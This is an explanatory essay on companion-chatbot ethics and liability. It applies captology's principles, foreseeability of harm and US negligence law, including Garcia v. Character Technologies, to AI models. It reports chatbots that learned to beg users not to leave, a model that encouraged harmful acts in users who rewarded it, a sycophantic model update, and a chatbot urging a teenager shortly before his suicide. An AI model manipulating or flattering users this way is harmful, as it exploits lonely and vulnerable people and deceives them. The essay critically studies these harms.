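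This method helps designers consider people they might otherwise forget. If a companion app keeps someone talking until two in the morning, the company gains time on the app, and the user perhaps gains some comfort but loses sleep. The user's partner, who never installed the app, may lose out too. The method is less helpful for deciding whether the gains justify the losses. Employees lose privacy and trust in both of Fogg's monitoring examples, but many people would accept a check on hand washing in a restaurant and object to a record of everything staff read online.

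The ethics chapter of *Persuasive Technology* also lists six concerns particular to computers.

- The novelty of the technology can mask its persuasive intent.
- Persuasive technology can exploit the positive reputation of computers.
- Computers can be "proactively persistent".
- Computers control the interactive possibilities.
- Computers can affect emotions but can't be affected by them.
- Computers cannot shoulder responsibility.

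Smashing Magazine's *The Ethics Of Persuasion* (2018) presented these to web designers as advantages that interactive technology has over its users. Several apply more strongly to chatbots than to the software of 2003. A companion app can start a conversation as well as prolong one, and the company decides whether the chatbot argues when the user tries to leave.

The fifth concern needs some care, because a chatbot does change its replies when a user describes being upset. But a person who begs a friend to stay risks embarrassment, and will probably stop if the friend gets annoyed. A chatbot can make the same plea every night without risking embarrassment.

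The sixth concern is people's responsibility for what computers do. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander described an automated Volkswagen factory that unexpectedly sped up in 1991 and sent many cars off the assembly line into a wall. They observed that when computers make serious mistakes, people often blame the programmers first, the users second and Mother Nature third. Under captology, if a company blames its chatbot for a harmful reply, the blame still has to go to some person or organisation.

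### A chatbot that begs the user to stay

Suppose a companion app detects a goodbye and sends a line that a designer has written: "Please don't go. I get so lonely without you." De Freitas and colleagues found replies much like this in their study of farewells. Suppose also that the designer's motivation is subscription income, which is neutral in the same way as the farmer's.

The intended outcome is that the user stays for a few more minutes after saying they want to leave. This sounds harmless, since a friend might ask for the same. In his doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, written after more than ten years at Google, James Williams (2017) compares deception, in which a persuader knowingly moves someone away from the truth, with distraction, in which a persuader knowingly moves someone away from their own goals. He suggests that perhaps we shouldn't treat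 distraction as the lesser wrong, as we usually do.

The method is easier to fault. The software isn't lonely, so the line appears to break the seventh principle, against misinforming people. A company might reply that the user knows the character is fictional, and that nobody accuses a novelist of lying. That would be a good defence if the line affected only the story, but it is a false claim meant to change how a real person spends their evening.

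The line probably breaks two more principles. The sixth would require the company to tell users that it wrote the line to keep them on the app. The exception for an otherwise ethical goal is hard to claim when the goal is longer sessions. The golden rule would require the designer to accept the same treatment from an app they used themselves. If the character also brought up something the user had told it in confidence, the fourth principle, on privacy, might apply as well.

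A designer can therefore be in the wrong before the line has done anyone lasting harm. But suppose a user comes to depend on the app and stops seeing friends. Nobody intended this, so under the flow chart the designer is at fault only if this effect of such lines was reasonably predictable.

Now suppose no designer wrote the line. The company trained the chatbot to produce replies that people answer, and the chatbot learned to beg. The motivation is the same, and the intended outcome is still longer conversations. The begging is an unintended outcome of the training, so the chart applies to it too. The company could argue that it had no reason to expect the training to produce begging, or to expect the begging to harm anyone. The designer of a scripted line could make only the second argument.

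The company can no longer rely on the first argument once its staff have seen the begging in the logs and kept the model anyway. The argument may have been weak from the start if the company released the model without testing how it responds to goodbyes. The seventh principle also applies more directly here than most of the others, because Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander worded it as a requirement on the technology. A chatbot that tells users it is lonely may therefore violate the principle even if nobody at the company decided to mislead users.

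### When nobody intended the behaviour

A chatbot trained for engagement meets Fogg's definition of persuasive technology. A harder case is a chatbot that became clingy without an engagement target, perhaps because its pretraining text contained many clingy characters. Captology seems to exclude this case, since Fogg wrote in his 2003 book that "captology does not include unintended consequences". Robert Johnson, an early reviewer, singled out that sentence for criticism.

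Bernardine Atkinson, a researcher at Charles Darwin University in Australia, took up this complaint in *Captology: A Critical Review* (2006). She agreed with Fogg that an unintended change in someone's behaviour is not persuasion, but argued that the field should still take responsibility for such changes when its designs cause them. She also argued that the field needed a word for these changes, and proposed "compusuasion".

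The criticism applies fairly to Fogg's definition but less so to his ethics. In 1998 Fogg asked researchers to study the unintended side effects of persuasive technology, publish what they found and take or advocate action if a product was harmful. The ethics chapter of *Persuasive Technology* has a section on responsibility for unintended outcomes. Berdichevsky and colleagues also extended their framework to technologies that change people's attitudes or behaviour by accident. They thought such effects needed particular attention because users don't expect them and aren't on guard against them.

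A clingy chatbot with no engagement target would therefore fall outside captology as Fogg defined it, but its maker could still be at fault under captology's ethics. The word "compusuasion" doesn't help much in judging fault, because it covers both unforeseeable accidental effects and those that a week of testing would have revealed. A designer is at fault only for the second kind.

Atkinson also objected to describing computers as persuaders, because they are "machines that perform their designers' intent". This is true of the scripted line but only partly true of a trained chatbot. Meta's assistant learned to say "bye" to people who were still talking, which its designers almost certainly did not intend.

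James Williams thought that the field looked for intent in too few places. A company's commercial aims can shape a product even if the people designing it disagree with those aims or don't know about them. He also argued that the kind of intention people usually attribute to designers can exist entirely within a technological system. To decide whether a system counts as persuasive, he suggested checking whether it has three parts:

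- a representation of a goal;
- a measurement of the relevant change in the user;
- a mechanism that compares the measurement with the goal.

The measurement must be at least as specific as the goal. An app meant to get someone running every day doesn't meet this requirement if it checks only whether they ran at some point that week.

A chatbot trained for engagement has all three parts if we count the whole training process as the system. The goal is that the user writes again, the server logs record whether this happens, and the training favours replies that achieve it. A chatbot whose developer never measured engagement has none of them, however clingy it is. The test can also expose a mismatch between what a company claims to want and what it pursues. If the stated goal is users' well-being but the company measures only how long they stay, its system isn't persuading anyone towards well-being.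 (None of this makes the system a moral agent. A thermostat has a goal, a sensor and a comparison between the two.)

Blame is still difficult to assign when many people have shaped a system whose behaviour is hard to predict. *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology* argues that these two features make traditional ethical assessment difficult, and that users should take a more active part in responsibility. The 1999 framework allows several people to be fully accountable at once, but gives no measure of how much testing is enough for a chatbot that can say almost anything.

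### The user's free choice

Users of a companion app chose to install it, can close it whenever they like, and mostly know that the character is software. On one view, the company is therefore no more to blame when they stay up late using it than a novelist is when someone stays up late reading a gripping book.

Captology gives users some responsibility too. Berdichevsky and colleagues considered it morally irresponsible to play a persuasive slot machine without thinking about the stakes, including the chance of gambling more than one can afford. But they applied this duty only to people who know the technology is persuasive, and still placed most of the responsibility on the creators. Under the 1999 view, the user's choice doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, just as Fannie's choice doesn't excuse Brian.

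Much then depends on what users know. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 28-year-old woman, Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo. She told it to be dominant and protective, and it invented two other lovers for itself. She had clearly chosen the fiction and didn't believe that Leo was real, but said that "the effects that he has on my life are real". But a user who knows that a character is fictional may not know which replies the company rewarded in training, and knowing that would reveal an attempt to keep them talking.

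Atkinson concluded that persuasion through a computer is ethical only if users know about the intention from the start. She compared this disclosure to the words "Advertisement only" in Australian newspapers. A companion app could meet her condition by announcing, before the first conversation, that the company designed the character to make people want to come back. This would be more honest, but it might have little effect on users, since people in Fogg and Nass's experiment enjoyed flattery from a computer even when they knew it was empty.

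In *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, Naomi Jacobs (2019) proposes a higher standard for health apps. Users would consent separately to the goal, the persuasive tools, the individual interactions, and the company's use of their data. An app for people who want to drink less might ask whether they agree to receive up to five text messages a day. By analogy, a companion app would have to ask, "May this character try to stop you when you say goodbye?" Users would also need an easy way to change their minds later. Jacobs concedes that people tend to click through terms without reading them, but thinks that short, separate questions would help.

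She also considers whether people need such protection when they could stop using the product. She answers that some can't stop easily, because of psychological dependence or outside pressure. One of her examples is a person recovering from burnout whose return to work is tied to an app.

Dependence is a particular problem for the free-choice objection in the case of companion chatbots, because the objection relies on users being able to leave, and a design that makes them more attached may weaken that ability. Many people can easily stop using a chatbot, however, and for them the choice is real. An adult who enjoys a clingy character without losing sleep has little to complain about. Free choice is therefore a better defence against blame for an occasional late night than for serious dependence.

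### Vulnerable users

Some users can't recognise persuasion well enough to bear the responsibility they would otherwise have under captology. Smashing Magazine mentions children, older people and other vulnerable users. A thirteen-year-old who doesn't realise that a chatbot character's sadness serves a business purpose has made a less informed choice than an adult who does.

Jacobs distinguishes several sources of vulnerability. Some are part of being human, such as the need for other people, while others come from a person's circumstances, and a few come from something meant to help. She imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who uses a pill bottle that flashes when a dose is due and can report missed doses to relatives. The bottle helps her live alone, but she may feel unable to refuse her family access to the reports and fear that they will use them to move her into a nursing home. A companion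 chatbot could similarly comfort a lonely person while making it harder for them to turn to anyone else.

Jacobs's other example is Elisa, who has an eating disorder and uses the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. The app rewards people for meeting their targets and lets them compare themselves with others. This suits many users, but research Jacobs cites found that people with eating disorders used the app widely and believed it contributed to their symptoms.

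She uses these cases to criticise the golden rule. A designer who asks "Would I mind this?" assumes that users are like designers. A designer with a partner and a busy social life might find "I get so lonely without you" sweet, and approve it for people who hear nothing as affectionate from anyone else all day.

The golden rule can partly survive this criticism. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander defended it with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing rules without knowing which person in society you will be. A designer who might turn out to be the lonely user has a reason to care what the line does to lonely people. But designers can't learn the facts of other people's lives by imagining them. Jacobs wants designers to learn these facts from the people concerned, and warns that designers lack good tools for doing so with vulnerable people, who are often less able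 to express their needs.

The rule about predictable outcomes works better when users differ. A designer who isn't allergic to latex can still know that some people are. Similarly, a company can expect that some of its users will be isolated, very young or in crisis without knowing which ones. If it markets a product to lonely people, it can't reasonably claim that loneliness among its users was unforeseeable.

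### Novels, games and continuing control

The word "captology" remains rare in the chatbot debate. World Wide Words, a word-history site, describes it as "still relatively unusual" outside Fogg's group at Stanford. *Persuasive Systems*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, still gives it as another name for the field. The Stanford lab calls Fogg's 1998 paper required reading for all its students and members, according to a statement reproduced on LittleSis.

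Voinea and colleagues reach a similar rule without using the word in their argument. They treat chatbots as fictional characters, drawing on the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that fiction works like a child's game of make-believe. People can feel real emotion about a character without believing it exists. They then compare the control creators have over novels, video games and chatbots.

A novelist controls every word of a book until it is published, but has little control after that. Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, and reports followed of young men killing themselves in imitation of its hero. He could issue a revised edition, but he could not otherwise change the text people were reading. Game developers, by contrast, can watch how people play and update the game. Riot Games, for example, used data on players' behaviour in *League of Legends* to identify and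 discourage abuse.

Chatbot companies have less control over the words than either, since the user and the model produce the story together. Voinea and colleagues argue that this doesn't reduce their responsibility, because these companies can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. Replika, for instance, updated its chatbots to reduce erotic role-play after noticing that they were sexually harassing users. On this account, a company is responsible for harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen that kind of harm and the company could have acted to prevent it.

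Voinea and colleagues also address the defence that chatbot stories are just fiction. They call the stories "leaky" fiction because they take place in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, draw on the chatbot's memory of the user's real life and never end. For example, a chatbot might tell a user how much it missed them when they didn't write the day before. They argue that companies which blur the line between fiction and reality can't then put all the blame on users who lose track of it, especially children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments.

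Voinea and colleagues hold companies responsible for risks they could anticipate from the design alone, such as one-sided attachment, as well as for harms that monitoring reveals. A company that kept no logs would notice less harm, but it would still be responsible for those foreseeable risks. Their proposal that companies watch for distress and compulsive use in real time also raises a privacy problem, because companion apps hold some of the most intimate conversations people have. A company that followed both this advice and the 1999 principles would have to limit who sees the results.

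Continuing control also matters less if a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Once others run their own copies, the developer is nearly in Goethe's position. Under the 1999 rule, it would still be responsible for whatever it could have predicted before release.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's 1999 framework deals mostly with what a designer should foresee while making a product. If a company keeps a chatbot on its own servers and can read the logs and change the model every week, the framework mainly needs to be extended to cover what the company can foresee after launch. Harm that nobody could have predicted at launch may be reasonably predictable six months later, after the first few hundred complaints, which would move it to a different row of their chart. Voinea and colleagues argue that withdrawing the chatbot may be the responsible choice if grave harm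 keeps recurring despite serious efforts to prevent it.

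## Were the harms reasonably predictable?

By the middle of 2024, chatbot developers had good reason to expect that some people would grow attached to their products and that a few would come to harm. They couldn't have known before release who those people would be. Whether that excuses them depends on what they supposedly should have done.

### What a company would have to foresee

Suppose a companion app has ten million users. One of them, a lonely fifteen-year-old called Sam, stops seeing friends and starts writing to the chatbot about suicide. The company might have foreseen that some of its users would come to harm, that lonely teenagers would, or that Sam in particular would.

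How much the company must have foreseen depends on the complaint. Critics who argue that it should have tested for dependence, or removed begging replies for everyone, need only show that it could expect harm to somebody. Those who argue that it should have checked ages or given teenagers a less clingy character must show that it could expect harm to that kind of user. Those who argue that it should have stepped in on the night Sam described a plan must show that it had information about Sam, which in practice means Sam's own messages.

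Captology's rule about predictable outcomes doesn't require a company to foresee harm to a particular person, since in Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's allergy example, fault depends on how common the allergy is. (Courts apply their own tests.) But the company must be able to expect that its design would contribute to the harm, because some of any ten million people will be miserable whatever app they use.

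### Warnings before modern chatbots

The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built a simple scripted chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s and was disturbed by how quickly people formed a relationship with it. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a Public Citizen report (Claypool, 2023), quotes his remark that very short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He seems to have meant that people believed a simple program understood them, not that they became psychotic. His experience gave later developers reason to expect that people would feel a personal connection to a chatbot, but little evidence about the effects of regular, long-term use.

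In 1999, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander described something closer to a companion chatbot. Each year, their lab asked students to invent ethically troubling persuasive technologies, which it called "dark side" designs. One of these fictional products, "My Secret Pal", was a doll that told children its secrets. Children would tell it theirs in return, and their parents could later search a record of what they said to take better care of them. Similarly, a companion chatbot can claim to have had a hard day, which invites the user to describe theirs, and then save the answer. But Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander used the doll to illustrate a threat to privacy, and did not suggest that a child might come to prefer it to other children.

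On 7 November 2006, Fogg took his concerns to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The agency was holding hearings on the technology of the coming decade, and Fogg took part by video and phone. According to the FTC transcript, he said that he usually looked on the good side of persuasive technology but was going to "worry a little bit". He warned that people would trust websites, strangers and videos that didn't deserve it, that video games would teach players false ideas about cause and effect, sometimes deliberately, and that companies would practise what he called persuasion profiling.

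A persuasion profile records which tactics work on a particular person. Fogg said he was vulnerable to challenges and to anything that gets measured. A website could learn this and use it on his next visit. It could also sell the profile, so that a car salesman could buy it along with Fogg's credit report. Fogg also expected that people would have no clear sign when a computer was persuading them.

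This resembles what a chatbot learned to do in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where it encouraged harmful acts only in users who rewarded it for doing so. However, Fogg didn't mention chatbots, companionship or dependence. He closed by saying that after privacy, "the next layer is about vulnerability", but the session was out of time and the next speaker returned to data storage. The FTC's *Protecting Consumers in the Next Tech-ade* (2008), a staff report on the hearings, calls many of the panellists' predictions "spot on", but its examples there concern changes in what people buy, how companies advertise and how customers pay.

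Fogg now writes on his website that the warnings in his textbook were "surprisingly accurate". He is judging his own work, but his account of profiling was largely right. It gave developers reason to worry about personalised manipulation, but much less reason to worry about loneliness.

Meanwhile, people in the technology industry were learning that engagement could become compulsive. In 2010 Fogg told MIT Technology Review that compulsive checking of Facebook was no accident, and the magazine noted that many of his former students worked at Facebook and Google. In June 2019 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Optimizing for Engagement". One witness was Tristan Harris, a former student of Fogg's who had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In *Written Testimony of Tristan Harris*, Harris (2019) called persuasive technology a "massively underestimated" force. A company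 that later trained a chatbot for engagement therefore had a well-known precedent, although it concerned feeds rather than conversations.

### Warnings about companions

In February 2023 Replika restricted erotic role-play, a change that Voinea and colleagues cite as a response to chatbots harassing users. Many distraught users complained online that companions they loved had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted suicide-prevention resources. The users' distress showed how strong these attachments could be, though its immediate cause was the company taking intimacy away. The episode was a warning against both encouraging dependence and ending it abruptly.

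By 2022, Replika had evidence that some users misunderstood what they were talking to. Claypool describes a Reuters report from that year in which the company said it received messages almost every day from people who believed their companions were sentient. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, compared this to believing in ghosts.

Claypool also describes the death of a Belgian father of two in early 2023. The man was already troubled and had spent several weeks talking to a character named Eliza on the Chai app. According to news reports, the chatbot sent him messages expressing love and jealousy, and he discussed killing himself to save the planet. Those facts gave every companion company a reason to test how its characters responded to a suicidal user, even though they can't establish that the chatbot caused his death. Chai Research published its paper on selecting replies for engagement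 in the same year.

In September 2023 Claypool drew on such cases to warn that young people, older people and people with mental illness were at greater risk of manipulation, and that chatbots could validate harmful thoughts and encourage self-harm. He also argued that human-like behaviour was a choice, because companies already paid contractors to make their models less abusive and could have paid to make them less misleadingly human. A company might have discounted Public Citizen's conclusions because the group was campaigning for regulation, but it could still have checked the underlying cases.

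In 2024, MIT researchers Pataranutaporn and Mahari added a warning about compulsive use in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*. They described AI companionship as a "giant, real-world experiment" and quoted OpenAI's chief technology officer as saying that AI could be "extremely addictive". They also acknowledged that nobody fully understood the risks. Given that uncertainty, it would be unfair to blame a developer for failing to predict how many people would become dependent, but developers should still check whether anyone has.

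### What OpenAI wrote about its own model

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report from August 2024, is better evidence of what a developer knew than any outside warning. During early tests, some people wrote to the model as if they had bonded with it, for example "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign but wanted to study what might happen over longer periods. It suggested that people who socialised with the model might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. It also recognised that a model that remembers details and completes tasks for the user could lead to "over-reliance and dependence".

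OpenAI did follow this up, notably in the four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab. But its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, didn't include emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies until October 2025, more than fourteen months after the system card, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update during that gap, in April 2025.

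OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that emotional dependence was unpredictable, since its own staff had raised the possibility in writing. However, they had not predicted how common or severe it would be.

### Rare events in a very large audience

A short formula shows how quickly a rare harm becomes likely as the audience grows. If a design has the same independent chance *p* of causing a crisis in each of *n* users, the expected number of crises is *np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a million per user:

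| Users | Expected crises | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

If crises occurred independently, the number among 100 million users would usually fall between about 80 and 120. The real number would vary more, because one bad update reaches everyone at once.

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for chatbots, but a company can estimate what share of its users are already in trouble. OpenAI published such estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. The table multiplies them by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that month, and by the more recent figure of 1.2 billion.

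| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the same totals for 800 million users, but describes the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. OpenAI counted people who showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever they wanted from the conversation. Some users showed more than one kind of sign, so we can't just add the rows. The combined total for 800 million users is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at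 all.

The estimates also include false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning suicide in a given week, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.19% of users, and just over half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't give its error rates in the post, and warns that better methods could change the estimates materially. The estimates are a rough guide to the size of the problem, and those in the last column of the table are rougher still because they apply 2025 rates to a 2026 audience.

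These counts don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. As OpenAI notes, such distress exists in every society, and the totals rise with the number of users. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025. At constant rates of distress, every total would have doubled by October even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's health.

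The attachment figure is slightly different, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. The product must therefore be part of the cause, even if loneliness is too. This doesn't show whether the attachment harmed these users.

The counts matter for foreseeability even if ChatGPT caused none of the distress. A pharmacist can expect customers to be already ill, and so has reason to be careful about what they take. Similarly, a company with 1.2 million possibly suicidal users a week can expect its chatbot's mistakes to reach some of them. Even if the chatbot responded well to 99% of them, 12,000 would get a bad response every week.

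### In the developers' defence

Developers can fairly object that the harms look more predictable now than they did at the time. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A list of past warnings can also make the harms seem more predictable than they were, because whoever compiles it will tend to choose the warnings that came true.

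The students' dark designs are a good example. Alongside "My Secret Pal", Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander described "The Missionary", a glowing necklace for religious converts. It would fade unless the wearer regularly recharged it at a place of worship, and missionaries would then hurry out to restore the wearer's faith. A determined reader could call this a prophecy of apps that send a reminder when a streak is about to lapse, since they work rather like the necklace, but nobody now treats it as one.

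The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what a company wrote at the time or could have learned from an ordinary test. The GPT-4o system card is strong evidence because its date is known and it concerns the company's own product. ELIZA and the FTC hearing are much weaker evidence.

Developers can also say that most of the warnings were vague or about something else. Fogg was discussing websites and games, and the maker of a homework assistant might have assumed that Replika's problems were specific to companion apps. Even Claypool, who expected serious trouble, wrote of "unique, unprecedented, and unexpected harms". Designers can't tell from a general warning which reply to change, but they can still get ideas from it about what to test. Once people began to confide in general-purpose assistants, their makers had less reason to think the warnings didn't apply to them.

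Many developers reasonably expected chatbots to do good. Lonely people might find comfort in them, and trials since then have found some comfort, though mostly brief. But people can expect a benefit and still foresee a harm, as drug companies routinely do. The benefit matters more to whether releasing the product was justified, and the flow chart in the 1999 article is a poor guide to that question. Read literally, it would put the maker of almost any useful drug at fault for its known side effects. The principle behind the chart is more sensible. It says that creators should "contend with" predictable outcomes, and a warning or a safeguard could be a way of doing that.

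A better defence is that careful testing can miss harmful behaviour. If a chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one failure. Dependence may take weeks to develop, so a short test can't reproduce it. Experts also sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to users in distress, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

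Only a company that ran suitable tests can use this defence. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the April 2025 update. It later wrote tests for the areas it had neglected, and the GPT-5 model it had released that August met its standard in only 50% of the test conversations about emotional reliance and 27% of those about psychosis, mania or delusions. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the tests around cases its models were handling poorly, so the scores make the model look worse than it was in everyday use. They are still good evidence that a developer who looked for such failures before release could have found some.

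### What a company can learn after release

OpenAI could estimate how common distress was because it can detect signs of it in real conversations. It also reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models, so its software must identify individual conversations while they are still going on.

Once the company has used this monitoring to count users who show signs of dependence, it can't say that it had no reason to expect any. It could also learn which kinds of people are most at risk by checking whether these users tend to be young or to write late at night. And if a user has described a plan for suicide, the company may have evidence about that particular person, which it could not have had before release.

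How a developer should respond to a flag depends partly on how reliable the flagging software is. If half the people it flags are in no danger, showing all of them a helpline number would do little harm, but sending the police to all their homes could do a lot. A careless reply to a flagged user might therefore be inexcusable even if the flag isn't reliable enough to justify drastic action.

OpenAI's figures also weaken the excuses of companies that do less monitoring. A companion app with 200,000 weekly users would have about 300 a week showing signs of suicidal planning if its rate matched ChatGPT's. A company that markets such an app to lonely people has little reason to assume its rate is lower.

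Monitoring helps only if a company measures the right things. A company that counts only messages and return visits will mistake a dependent user for a loyal customer. Before the warnings of 2023 and 2024, a developer might have made that mistake innocently, but a company that still measures only engagement would be much harder to excuse.

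## Do courts recognise a duty of care for chatbot design?

At least one American court has accepted that a chatbot company can owe its users a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause them foreseeable harm. A federal judge in Florida did so in May 2025, in a case about a fourteen-year-old's suicide. She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and the parties settled before a jury heard any evidence. Dozens of other suits are under way. The most useful verdicts so far come from social media cases, in which juries found against Meta twice in 2026.

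### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence has four elements in American law. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been. They must also show that the breach caused them damage of a kind the law compensates. To prove causation, they must show that the damage wouldn't have happened without the breach (cause in fact) and that it isn't too remote from the breach (proximate cause).

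Product liability concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. A chatbot could be defective because of its design or because the company failed to warn of a danger.

Courts usually judge a design by the risk-utility test, which weighs its danger against its usefulness. The claimant normally points to a safer alternative that the company could feasibly have used. The test varies by state, however. Florida's courts mainly ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either approach, and if a claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

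Foreseeability comes into most of these questions, but what the company must have foreseen changes from one to the next.

| Legal question | What a reasonable company would have foreseen |
|---|---|
| Duty | That this kind of activity could harm people like the claimant |
| Breach | How likely and how serious the harm was, since both affect how much care is reasonable |
| Proximate cause | The general type of harm, though not exactly how it came about |
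| Design defect | The risks that a safer design would have reduced |
| Failure to warn | The risks that a warning would have covered |

The table omits cause in fact and damage because neither depends on foreseeability. A company that foresaw an injury isn't liable for it if its product didn't cause it. Under captology's ethics, by contrast, a designer who writes a dishonest line is in the wrong even if nobody is harmed.

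### A begging farewell in court

Suppose that every night for months, a companion app answers sixteen-year-old Leah's goodbyes with messages like "Please don't go. I get so lonely without you." She sleeps badly, stops seeing her friends, and ends up in hospital with severe depression, and her parents sue.

The plaintiffs could probably establish a duty, at least in a court that follows the Florida ruling, because the company released the app to the public and could change its replies at any time.

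For breach, lawyers often start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that removing the begging replies would cost the company $2 million a year. The app has 10 million users, the replies make one user in a million seriously ill each year, and each illness costs $500,000. The expected loss is then 10 × $500,000, or $5 million, so keeping the replies is careless. If they harm only one user in 10 million, the expected loss is $500,000 and the company wins. Nobody has measured the real rate. The two sides would also argue about B, because some of that $2 million is income from people who were trying to leave.

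The design claim looks easier. A plain "good night" is a safer alternative to a manipulative farewell, and it is clearly feasible, since one of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited never used such farewells. The company could argue that some adults enjoy a clingy character, but it could let them opt in.

Leah's parents would have to show that a warning, for example that characters may try to keep users talking, would have made a difference. Leah might well have ignored it, but her parents might have deleted the app.

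Causation is the hardest part. The court would have to compare what happened to Leah with what would have happened if the same app had politely said good night, not with how she would have fared without the app. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, even the most effective tactic delayed people only briefly. Leah's depression would count as damage, but a few lost minutes each evening would not. Her lawyers would need evidence from her chat logs that she kept trying to leave, kept being talked out of it, and went to bed later and later. They would still have to address the possibility that she was becoming depressed anyway.

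### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The main account of her case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order in which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true.

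Garcia alleged that her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Messages from one character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. Within a couple of months he became withdrawn and left his school basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character that he would come home to her. The chatbot's reply urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments afterwards.

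Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had designed its characters to keep children online for as long as possible, giving them human mannerisms, constant validation, a detailed memory and possessiveness. She also said her lawyers had reviewed Sewell's final messages but that she had not been allowed to read them because the company called them trade secrets.

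Judge Conway rejected one argument for a duty and accepted another. Florida law can require a defendant to prevent someone's suicide if it has taken custody of them, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of Sewell, and the judge found no authority for treating control over an app as equivalent. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who is in a position to control that risk. The judge held that, if the allegations were true, releasing Character.AI to the public met this test, so the company had a duty to reduce the risk or see that others took sufficient precautions.

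She relied on what the defendants allegedly knew. The founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into the text such models produce. That warning is fairly general and doesn't mention suicide or teenagers, but it was enough at this stage because the duty concerns a general risk to the public. Proving breach would have required much more specific evidence.

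Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, so the judge allowed the product liability claim only as far as it concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. She cited complaints about the lack of age checks, the lack of tools for reporting a problem, and characters that stuttered or said "Uhm" like people. She reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

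Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. The judge let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had pointed out that video games and social media are protected but had not explained how a chatbot resembles them. She noted that a person who decides to exclude a message makes an expressive choice, and that it is less clear that anyone makes such a choice when a language model produces the words.

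The judge let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

The judge also kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had contributed to the model itself and provided computing services tailored to the company's needs. If that were true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component. The judge held that supplying technology similar to Google's published research would not be enough to make it responsible. A developer that rents its model to companion apps can't be sure from this ruling that it would avoid liability for what they do with it, and the risk is greater if it helps them build the product.

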